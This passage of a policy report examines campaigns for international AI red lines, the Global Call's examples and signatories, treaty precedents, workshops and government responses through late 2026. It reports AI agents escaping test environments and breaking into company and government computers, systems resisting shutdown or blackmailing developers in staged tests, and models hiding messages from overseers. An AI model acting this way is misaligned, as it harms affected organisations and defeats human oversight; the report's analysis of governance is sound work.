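- Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Liang Zheng and Xianyuan Zhan, all of Tsinghua University;
- Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance;
- Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence;
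- Tang Jie, founder of the developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu;
- Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI.

Another four, including two university teachers, appear further down the open list. Four Chinese organisations also signed: Z.ai, the Beijing academy, Zeng's institute and the Shanghai AI Research Institute.

The nine Chinese signatories make up about 3 per cent of the more than 300 names, whereas about half of those who signed the Beijing statement worked in China. The Global Call is therefore mostly a Western and international campaign with some Chinese support, but some of its Chinese signatories are influential. The Carnegie Endowment describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and according to MIRI, Xue, Yao and Zeng all help to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association. At least five of the nine had already signed an IDAIS statement,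 so the letter showed little new Chinese concern.

The best-known signatories from American developers are Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security; and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. At least 17 other people from Google DeepMind, eight from Anthropic and four from OpenAI also signed, and many of them work on safety. A few people from Microsoft and one from Meta signed too.

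They signed as individuals. None of these companies signed, and neither did their chief executives. Z.ai did sign as a company, asking governments to hold every advanced developer to shared thresholds although it has not published a safety framework of its own.

### Ten examples and no endorsed line

The signatories did not agree on any particular red line. The organisers give ten examples on the campaign's page, but say that the campaign does not focus on endorsing specific red lines and that scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions together. Six of the examples restrict how people use AI, and the other four restrict what AI systems can do, which the organisers call behaviours.

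| Example on the campaign's page | Type | Nearest Beijing line |
|---|---|---|
| Letting AI launch nuclear weapons or take critical command decisions | Use | None |
| Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control | Use | None |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | None |
| AI that passes itself off as human | Use | None |
| Sexual abuse images of children, and hidden or manipulative contact with minors | Use | None |
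| Manipulating large populations with better-than-expert persuasion | Use | None |
| Uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | Cyberattacks |
| Deploying AI that helps to develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Assisting weapon development |
| AI able to copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation | Behaviour | Autonomous replication or improvement |
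| AI that nobody can immediately shut down once people lose control of it | Behaviour | None, though the Oxford statement called for shutdowns |

The organisers have added children and persuasion to the list since the launch. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN*, an AFP report from that week, mentions nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons, surveillance, social scoring, cyberattacks and impersonation, but neither of the later additions.

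Only three of the campaign's ten examples closely match a Beijing line, and two of those are weaker. The Beijing line on cyberattacks bans the ability itself. Under the campaign's example, a company could build a system with that ability as long as it released the system only with controls. This is closer to what the scientists proposed in London the following April. The example on weapons covers only deployment, so a developer could still let its own staff use a dangerous model. The example on self-copying is about as strict as the Beijing line. It improves on the Beijing wording by covering only "significant" self-improvement, which excludes trivial cases, though regulators would have to decide what is significant.

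The campaign's examples leave out two of the Beijing red lines, on power seeking and on deceiving designers or regulators. Power seeking is hard to define, so leaving it out makes the list easier to enforce. Leaving out deception is more serious, because inspectors need tests that a model cannot fool in order to enforce most of the examples on model behaviour.

The categories of uses and behaviours also overlap. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* lists impersonation under both. Banning it as a use makes it a crime for a fraudster to have a chatbot pose as somebody's daughter. If it is banned as a behaviour, the developer must build a chatbot that never claims to be human, whatever the fraudster types, which is much harder because people keep finding ways around a model's restrictions.

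The letter was easier to sign because it did not endorse its examples of red lines. The last example, read strictly, could rule out powerful open-weight models, because nobody can shut down downloaded copies. Z.ai publishes such models but could sign the letter without accepting that example, and other signatories could likewise reject examples they disliked.

### Enforcement and the plan for 2026

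The organisers expect enforcement to work at three levels. A treaty would set common rules, so that a company could not escape them by moving to a laxer country. Each government would turn the treaty into national law, with a regulator to license advanced AI systems, order safety audits and impose severe penalties. An international technical body would write standard audit procedures and independently check that systems from any country or company complied with the red lines.

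The model for that body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. The two bodies would be more alike as institutions than in their tasks, since no instrument measures what an AI system can do. The organisers suggest that the international network of government AI safety institutes could do some of the work. The Future Society notes that this network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

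At the launch, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told reporters that the world would eventually need an independent institution "with teeth", The Verge Today reports. Russell said companies could comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. OpenAI was founded to build it, so Russell and OpenAI's chief scientist probably had different policies in mind when they signed the call.

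The organisers proposed five diplomatic steps:

1. A group of willing countries, perhaps from the G7's existing work on AI, would promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS.
2. The UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on which lines are clear and verifiable.
3. Governments would endorse a first set of lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026, turning the Seoul companies' promises into shared thresholds.
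4. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would consult scientists, companies and campaigners, and list the agreed lines in an outcome document in Geneva in July.
5. By the end of 2026, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution that welcomed the lines and invited negotiations, or ministers from willing countries would launch negotiations on a binding treaty.

This plan is more modest than the letter. More than 200 people signed a call for operational red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, but even if all five steps had gone perfectly, governments would only have been starting to negotiate a treaty by then, with no inspectors or penalties in place. The organisers could say that a political agreement on which lines to draw would satisfy the letter, and that enforcement would follow. Such an agreement is a reasonable goal for 15 months, but it is somewhat less than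 the letter asked for.

### The treaty precedents

To show that governments can agree on red lines, the organisers list eight international agreements, several of them from the Cold War. The features that matter most for AI are whether anyone could check that countries complied and whether the most powerful countries took part. The table uses the organisers' dates.

| Agreement | How countries checked compliance | The United States, Russia and China |
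|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | IAEA inspections in countries without nuclear weapons | All joined (China in 1992) and kept their own weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | No inspections | All joined; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | Countries report their own production and trade | All joined |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Inspections of declared stockpiles and factories | All joined |
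| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Countries report on themselves | None joined |
| UN Declaration on Human Cloning (2005) | None; it is not binding | The United States voted for it and China against |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | IAEA safeguards on members | None joined |
| High Seas Treaty (2025) | Countries report on themselves | In September 2025 the United States and China had signed but not ratified it, and Russia had not signed |

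Only the Chemical Weapons Convention combines thorough inspections with equal obligations for all three powers. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. But diplomats spent over a decade negotiating it, and its inspectors look for physical substances. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has inspectors, but it let the great powers keep the nuclear weapons it denied to everyone else. A similar AI treaty would let American and Chinese companies cross the red lines and stop only the companies furthest from crossing them.

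The cloning declaration is the weakest example. The organisers cite it as evidence that countries can agree on binding rules, but it is non-binding and passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

A reader of the launch post objected to the campaign citing the Biological Weapons Convention, because the Soviet Union had run a secret weapons programme. Some Soviet biologists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, since a treaty without verification would otherwise have no point. An organiser replied that the letter mentions enforcement because the team knew about this history, and offered to look into adding a caveat. By July 2026 the campaign's page still had no caveat about the convention, but the organisers had added the Chemical Weapons Convention and pointed to its verification body, which answers the objection better than a caveat would.

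They had also added the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, to show that middle powers and campaigners can make binding law without the great powers. They can, and the same approach could work for some of the ten examples. If fifty countries ban AI systems that pose as people, they can enforce the ban on any company that sells to their citizens. But a treaty would do little about dangerous capabilities unless the United States and China joined.

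The mine treaty is also the best precedent for the deadline. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister challenged other governments to return and sign a ban by the end of the following year, and they did so 14 months later, partly because Canada didn't wait for the countries that disagreed. Negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol in about nine months with the great powers taking part, but they could add it to an existing general treaty on the ozone layer, and chemical companies were already working on substitutes for the banned gases. AI has no general treaty that includes both the United States and China, and nobody has a safe substitute for today's models.

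### Workshops since the launch

Three days after the launch, the organisers presented the letter at UN headquarters, at an event called AI Safety Connect. Iliadis raised the worry that red lines would "stop innovation". The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered that unregulated development is not the same as progress, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. Aguirre also called the letter evidence of "a very strong consensus". The letter shows wide support for having red lines, but it does not list any, so it does not show a consensus on what they should be.

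The organisers then tried to produce one. They held six workshops in six months, two in Paris and one each in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi. Officials came from the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark, among others. The organisers mention researchers from AI companies "in both the US and the East", but do not name the American or Chinese government among those represented.

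They report that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" at every workshop:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

The published results of the London workshop, held on 4 December 2025, partly support this. Participants raised all six areas, with children's safety and manipulation under one heading, but they also proposed two more: AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. The six are therefore the areas the workshops had in common, not everything participants wanted. "Independently" is also too strong, because the same campaign organised the workshops, the London session was explicitly built on the letter, and the letter's examples already included most of the six areas.

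The London participants were more specific than the letter, although The Future Society says none of the red lines they discussed had full consensus. One was to forbid AI systems to update their own weights while in use, which an inspector could check fairly easily. Another was to deny advanced models direct access to large financial services and to the computers the models run on, so that a model could not buy or take resources for itself. The participants also discussed banning models that can hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text.

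Other red lines from London were as vague as anything in the Beijing statement. One would keep a model off the market if it could shift beliefs or create emotional attachments on a scale that threatens the autonomy of "a large proportion of users". Participants admitted that manipulation is hard to define and that it is hard to prove a chatbot caused a particular psychological harm. Some opposed waiting for figures, because the damage may build up slowly and differ from person to person.

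Some work continues in other bodies. UNESCO's network of campaigners and academics on AI ethics has a subgroup on red lines. The organisers also point to the OPCW, which in March 2026 began listing ways people might misuse AI to make chemical weapons. That may be a better way to draw lines than a general workshop, because the OPCW's experts already know which steps in making a weapon are difficult.

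The organisers are less careful when they describe political support. They write that Premier Li Qiang, US Vice President JD Vance and Pope Francis have spoken in favour of binding international guardrails, and they count this as progress since the launch. But Pope Francis died five months before the launch. The claim about Vance is hard to reconcile with a speech by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, reports that Kratsios told the Security Council two days after the launch that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

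### Criticisms and replies

The Gizmodo headline *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* sums up the most obvious complaint, that the signatories urgently demanded red lines but left governments to decide what the lines are. The organisers answer that the exact wording has to come out of negotiations, and that they wanted the broadest and most influential coalition they could get.

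The Global Call for AI Red Lines drew a broad coalition. Its signatories included both PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, and the chief scientist of OpenAI. But these two are unlikely to want the same rules, so a diplomat cannot cite the 300 signatures as support for any particular rule. Yao, Bengio, Hinton and Russell had already signed a more specific statement in Beijing.

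Other critics found the examples too broad. One reader of the launch post argued that a ban on self-replication could cover evolutionary algorithms, which are ordinary programs that copy and vary candidate solutions to a problem. The same reader added that engineers design some control systems never to switch off. Another reader replied that people can stop any of these systems by cutting the power, and that an evolutionary algorithm's copies stay inside one program. These are good reasons not to consider such systems dangerous, but a treaty would still need more precise wording, such as limiting the self-replication ban to copies that run on other machines.

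A third reader asked why superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was not a red line. An organiser answered that the red line on self-improvement is meant to stop its precursors. The reader pointed out that laboratories already use AI in their research, and that having a person approve each step might not slow them down much. The Beijing statement left the same gap by making an exception for human approval. Campaigners who wanted a direct ban called for one the next month in a separate letter, the Statement on Superintelligence.

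The list also mixes very different harms. A nuclear war that AI started by mistake would be irreversible, so the case for an absolute prohibition is much stronger there than for chatbots that don't disclose they are AI. That is a consumer-protection problem, and a government that gets the rule wrong can change it the next year. The organisers call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", but the list includes mass surveillance, which many governments practise. They note that all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against it in 2021. That recommendation is not binding, so its adoption mainly shows how easily a government can agree to a line that nobody enforces.

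The mixture has some advantages. Many people care about children and chatbots but would ignore a warning about AI escaping control, and governments already have laws and regulators for some of these harms. If the diplomats split the list, they could agree quickly on the easier items. But they might then announce a success and leave out self-replication and cyberattacks.

David Manheim, writing about red lines in general rather than this letter, objects to drawing lines that nobody will enforce. He retells a joke about officials at a shrinking reservoir who keep moving the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign further down. The companies have done something similar with their own limits, loosening several as their models approached them. The organisers agree that voluntary limits are not enough, so they want a treaty and inspectors. Until those exist, Manheim's objection still applies, because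 each line that developers cross without consequences makes the next one less credible.

The last objection is that 15 months was never enough. The organisers argue that waiting would leave less room to act, both technically and politically. They cited a forecast that AI could become able to copy itself across the internet as early as late 2025, with 2027 as the middle estimate. In laboratory tests in 2026, AI came close enough to doing this to make the urgency look justified. But that does not mean governments could meet the deadline, and many of the campaign's own allies seem to have doubted that they could. The participants in London broadly agreed that countries should not wait for an ambitious treaty. They preferred to write red lines into public purchasing rules, conditions for financing and laws for particular industries, and to draft model laws that each country could adapt. The Future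 Society, which had helped to set the deadline, published that advice in February 2026, ten months before it expired.

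## What governments have done since the appeals

Governments had not agreed on any international red lines for AI by 6 December 2026, less than four weeks before the Global Call's deadline, and they will almost certainly miss it. They have made more progress on some of the scientists' other requests, such as testing models before release and telling each other about accidents. Most of that progress came after July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers.

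### The five steps planned for 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines describes its five steps as pathways that "could be envisaged", so it does not promise that any of them will happen. But most of the steps have dates, so they are a fair way to measure progress.

| Proposed step | What had happened by 6 December 2026 | Taken? |
|---|---|---|
| Willing countries promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for testing and oversight in September, in a statement of their own | Partly |
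| The UN's scientific panel publishes a brief on clear, verifiable lines | The panel published a preliminary report in July and a brief on AI agents in September | No |
| Governments endorse a first set of lines in Delhi in February | The campaign held a workshop there, and the United States rejected global governance of AI | No |
| The UN dialogue in Geneva lists agreed lines in an outcome document in July | Delegations from 163 countries came, and the co-chairs were to write a summary | No |
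| By December, the General Assembly welcomes the lines or ministers launch treaty talks | A committee split 79 to 57 over a Russian text on the UN's role in AI | No |

The later steps were also meant to build on the earlier ones, so a failure in February made them much harder.

AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, head of the American delegation in Delhi, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" on the last day of the summit, just before the expected leaders' statement. The campaign's account of its progress mentions its workshop in Delhi but no endorsement by governments, which it would surely have announced. In *Drawing the Line* (2026), Global Partners Digital, a group that campaigns for human rights online, recalls warning after the summit that AI governance was "drifting into a void".

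France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had named AI safety a priority, which made the G7 look more promising. But four of the group's seven members, including France, did not sign the September statement.

### The scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the annual dialogue on AI governance (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The panel has 40 members and gives all governments the same evidence about AI. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against (AP, 2026).

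The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who convened the dialogues, and Maria Ressa, who announced the Global Call. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) names the two Chinese members as Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert, and Song Haitao, who heads the Shanghai AI Research Institute, which had signed the Global Call.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence cannot write red lines or tell governments to ban anything, because its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", according to its *Preliminary Report* (2026). It could still explain which red lines an inspector would be able to check, as the campaign had hoped, but it had not published a brief on that.

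The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July. The panel found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. It also said that governments need solid evidence to regulate AI, but that the technology changes faster than researchers can study it, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters.

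In the Beijing statement, the scientists wanted developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines. The finding about guarantees strengthens an earlier objection to the statement. A regulator who insisted on a guarantee would have to refuse every advanced agent, but one who accepted a low probability of harm, as in the Venice proposal, could still approve some.

The panel can work quickly. OpenAI's agents escaped their tests in July, and the panel had published a brief on how they did it by the time the General Assembly opened in September, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

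### Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers, according to the United Nations.

The Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* criticizes a "glaring lack of clarity" about what the dialogue is for and how it relates to the AI summits. The co-chairs were to write a summary, which, unlike the outcome document the campaign wanted, does not need governments' agreement. The next session is in New York in May 2027. Governments will then consult each other before the Assembly reviews its wider agreement on digital policy at the end of 2027. The UN's timetable therefore runs a year past the Global Call's deadline.

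Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* describes a session on red lines in Geneva, which two coalitions of digital rights groups held with the office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. The participants wanted to derive red lines from human rights law and to ban or suspend uses of AI that are incompatible with it. That approach works well for restricting mass surveillance, because human rights law covers much of what a government may do to people. It is less useful for the dangers on the Beijing list, because there is very little in that law about matters such as whether a model may copy itself.

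### The human rights chief

Two months later, on 7 September, the High Commissioner, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. He called on countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines that AI must never cross. "The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged, but where is the action?" he asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

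Türk's choice of countries is sensible. The group is much smaller than the UN's 193 members, and it includes the countries with the power to stop a dangerous project, because they either host the developers or supply the chips and machinery the developers need. But it also includes the United States and China, and Türk cannot make either negotiate.

Türk also gave an unusually concrete test, saying that an AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. An inspector could recognise an escape more easily than an "undue" increase in power. The blackmail example is harder to apply, because researchers have mostly produced such behaviour in staged scenarios, and Türk did not say whether those should count. If they do, governments would have to act against several models that were already on sale.

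### Leaders of 21 countries

On 22 September 2026, exactly a year after the Global Call, the Dutch government published *A call for control of frontier AI models*. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it with the European Commission, making the group the closest thing to a coalition of willing countries. The signatories included Germany's chancellor and the prime ministers of Norway, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

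They made three sets of requests:

- Companies should test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise in evaluating AI.
- UN members should consider creating a body to set standards, verify compliance, and call states together when AI reaches agreed thresholds.

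Most of this resembles the Venice statement, which asked for outside audits, cooperation on incidents and an international body that might eventually set standards for verification. The main difference is that, at a threshold, the Venice statement would require the developer to produce a safety case, whereas the leaders' version has governments hold a meeting. A meeting could be useful if governments are ready to make decisions there, but it doesn't prohibit anything by itself.

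The other weakness is that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Without the first two, the signatories have no direct authority over the companies that make the strongest models. But those companies' customers include people in the signatories' markets, so developers would have a strong reason to test their models if the European Union and 21 countries refused to admit untested ones. The leaders did not threaten to do this.

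Britain may still try something similar. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. The campaign had also wanted an agreement through the G20, but a year earlier.

### A new deadline

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he spoke at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

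In effect, this moves the Global Call's deadline from the end of 2026 to late 2027 and weakens its demand, since a framework for managing risks need not prohibit anything. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was much firmer about weapons, saying that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons and that governments should urgently start negotiating a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. In September 2025 he had wanted that treaty finished within a year, but fourteen months later he was still asking for negotiations to begin. That is a bad sign for a second one-year deadline on a harder subject.

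The Barbados summit also showed why red lines compete with other demands at the UN. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but the summit's call to action was mainly for investment in AI for the global South. Participants also wanted shared pools of AI chips for countries that cannot afford their own. For a government with no AI industry, access to AI may be more pressing than control of frontier models.

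### The November vote

A vote in the General Assembly's committee on economic questions then showed how hard it would be to pass any resolution on red lines. In late November the committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports 42 abstentions and lists the co-sponsors as Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI in development. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

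The vote does not show that 57 countries oppose rules for AI. Norway and Canada voted against the draft, although their prime ministers had signed the September statement calling for tighter control. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The European Union complained that the text would influence a separate UN process before countries had discussed the substance. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

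The countries that most want oversight voted against a UN text on AI because of who wrote it, how it was written, or what it might pre-empt. A resolution with real prohibitions would face the same objections, as well as disagreement about the prohibitions.

AI has at least become a normal subject for heads of government. In the UN General Assembly's 2026 general debate, 128 of 194 delegations raised it, up from five in 2022, and more spoke about AI than about climate change, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

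### Has the United States changed its mind?

The United States has hardly changed its position on central international control of AI since Kratsios rejected the idea at the Security Council in September 2025. It argued then that the UN was the wrong place to manage AI and that it would rather work with like-minded countries, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. Later that year it voted against a UN resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one in 2024. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that Russia and North Korea were among the four countries that voted with the United States.

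On 23 September 2026, a year after his first speech, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". France had called the meeting, the Council's first on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems. Kratsios was slightly milder than in his first speech because he accepted that dialogue would happen, but he still ruled out the inspectors and binding rules that the scientists wanted.

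The United States has not rejected every kind of international cooperation on AI. At the General Assembly in 2025, President Trump proposed an AI verification system to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and said he hoped the UN could play "a constructive role". In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that the US was still talking to allies about coordinating responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

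The US government has also become more willing to check models at home. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes a system for reviewing models before release that is "voluntary" only in name. This meets part of the London scientists' request, which included tests before release. But Trump rejected calls to slow development, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That belief gives him little reason to accept a red line that might stop an American company first.

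### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments share one principle that resembles a red line. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Global Call's organisers cite this as an agreement that AI should never make such decisions, which is a fair paraphrase but sounds firmer than the presidents' statement. The presidents did not sign a treaty or provide for any checks, which would be very hard to carry out because neither country will let the other inspect the software in its nuclear command system.

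The agreement to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons required little of the United States and China, because neither government wants a computer to start a nuclear war and neither had to give up an existing system. Adopting the Beijing red lines would require more, because they forbid abilities that companies in both countries are already building into products.

When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed guardrails for AI and a possible official dialogue, but did not formalise the dialogue. On 20 September, after meeting China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that it had been established and might next meet in about two months. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that he also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries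 to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

Xi then came to Washington for a two-day summit with Trump, which ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation calls the result a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". The word "deal" seems too strong, because this was an American proposal and Bessent did not explain how it would work.

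Such a system could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese bank. Officials in Beijing would see an attack from American computers and might assume the US government had ordered it. With a notification system, US officials could call a named Chinese official, say it was an accident and explain what the agent was doing. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries would need designated contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. Sun thinks they could set this up without first trusting each other, as long as they accept that both are vulnerable.

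The proposal has two practical problems. First, the other government may not answer. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Second, a company may know about an incident long before its government does, or may not understand what it has seen, as happened at OpenAI before the July break-ins. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out that the proposal leaves out the private sector.

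The wider relationship between the United States and China was worsening at the same time. Less than two weeks before Bessent's announcement, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output. China denied the accusation.

### China's own steps

China has written some of the scientists' worries into official guidance. In September 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Its list of long-term risks includes AI that copies itself, acquires resources on its own, seeks power and tries to take control from people. Two of the five Beijing red lines concern the same behaviour. A second version of the framework, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

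The frameworks are guidance rather than law. They recommend managing these risks but, unlike red lines, do not forbid developers to build systems that pose them. Regulators could later turn the frameworks' official description of the risks into binding standards.

China has been more ambitious abroad. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and at the 2026 conference Xi spoke about loss of control. Mills (2026) reports in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that China released a "Xiong'an Vision" in October 2026, which favours rules centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. This approach appeals to governments that have had no say so far. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, most of them in the global South, had no part in seven major AI governance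 initiatives.

Beijing can support the UN without supporting red lines. Lim and Kok note that it objects to measures that could stop it catching up with the United States. A ban on dangerous capabilities might do that if it came into force while American companies were ahead. Open-source cooperation is also in tension with the London scientists' proposal to delay the release of the most capable open-weight models.

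### How much the scientists had to do with it

The strongest evidence that the appeals caused any of this is a participant's account, and the weakest is only that the timing coincides. No government has cited any of the six statements as the reason for a decision.

| Development | Evidence that the scientists caused it | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| US-China understanding on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Another cause is likelier | It was already American policy, and was not on the Beijing list |
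| China's safety frameworks, 2024 and 2025 | A participant says so | Ya-Qin Zhang said China had used the statements; the wording partly matches |
| Creation of the UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | Another cause is likelier | Governments had promised both in 2024, a year before the Global Call |
| Discussion of red lines at the Security Council, 2025 | A participant says so | Bengio described the Global Call to the Council |
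| Türk's call for red lines, 2026 | Only the timing fits | His office had worked on the subject with human rights groups |
| Statement by leaders of 21 countries, 2026 | The document cites scientists in general | It also cites company executives and recent incidents |
| US-China notification proposal, 2026 | Another cause is likelier | It followed AI agents' attacks on real companies |
| Guterres's one-year appeal, 2026 | Only the timing fits | He had wanted international rules for AI for years |

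The appeals' influence is easiest to judge in the case of the nuclear understanding. The United States, Britain and France committed to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China did so in November 2024. None of the scientists' statements had asked for this by then, and the Global Call came in September 2025.

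Zhang's claim, which FAR.AI quoted after the Venice meeting, covers many governments, including China's. China's 2024 framework supports it to some extent, because it came out six months after the Beijing statement and names two of the same dangers, self-copying and power seeking. But TC260 published the framework the day after the Venice dialogue ended, so only the first two statements could have influenced it. Its stated purpose was to carry out the government's own AI initiative of October 2023, which came before the Oxford statement. Chinese officials could also have learned of both dangers from AI safety research, where they had been standard worries for years. The Carnegie Endowment's account of Chinese "policy entrepreneurs" makes Zhang's claim more believable, and the ITU has said that such statements "informed" official talks, but neither links a particular rule to a particular statement.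 Without a drafter's account or a text that cites the dialogues, the claim rests mainly on Zhang's word.

Bengio addressed the Security Council in September 2025. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA and was one of the Global Call's lead organisers, quotes him telling members that 200 experts, former leaders and laureates had come together behind red lines. Segerie says almost all the members favoured regulation or some red lines. But the examples from the meeting are mostly about autonomous weapons, which Guterres had wanted to ban long before the campaign. China and France both spoke about human control of weapons, and neither endorsed a red line on self-copying or cyberattacks. The speech shows that the scientists had access to the Council, but it is weak evidence that they changed anyone's position.

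Governments promised to create the UN panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, on the advice of a UN advisory body. The scientists' ideas may have reached that body through Yi Zeng, who had signed the Oxford and Beijing statements, but he was only one of its 39 members. The scientists' influence on the panel's work is much easier to see, since Bengio co-chairs it. His role shows what a respected scientist can do inside an official body, but it is little evidence of what open letters achieve.

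The AI incidents of summer 2026 are the strongest rival explanation for the events of late that year. World leaders gather at the UN every September, which allows a comparison of 2025 and 2026. In September 2025 the Global Call was new and prominent, but no group of leaders issued a comparable statement. In September 2026, after the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, the leaders of 21 countries issued one, the Security Council held its first meeting on the subject, and the United States proposed its notification system. On the day of that meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Türk and the 21 leaders mentioned systems escaping their tests.

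Other factors complicate the comparison. The campaign had another year to lobby, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to call for slower development, which may have impressed politicians more than another letter from scientists. The incidents may also have made governments want to act, while the scientists supplied the ideas for what to do. The leaders' requests for outside testing, incident reports and verification fit that explanation. But by then the same ideas were in European law, company policies and the governments' own summit texts, so a minister's staff could have found them without reading the scientists' statements.

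## How far the AI dialogues match Pugwash

The nuclear scientists kept their public warning separate from their private talks. Eleven people signed the warning in 1955, and from 1957 a changing group met behind closed doors to argue about tests and missiles. Einstein's fame made him valuable as a signatory, but the talks needed people like Millionshchikov, who could carry an argument back to Moscow even though he was little known in the West.

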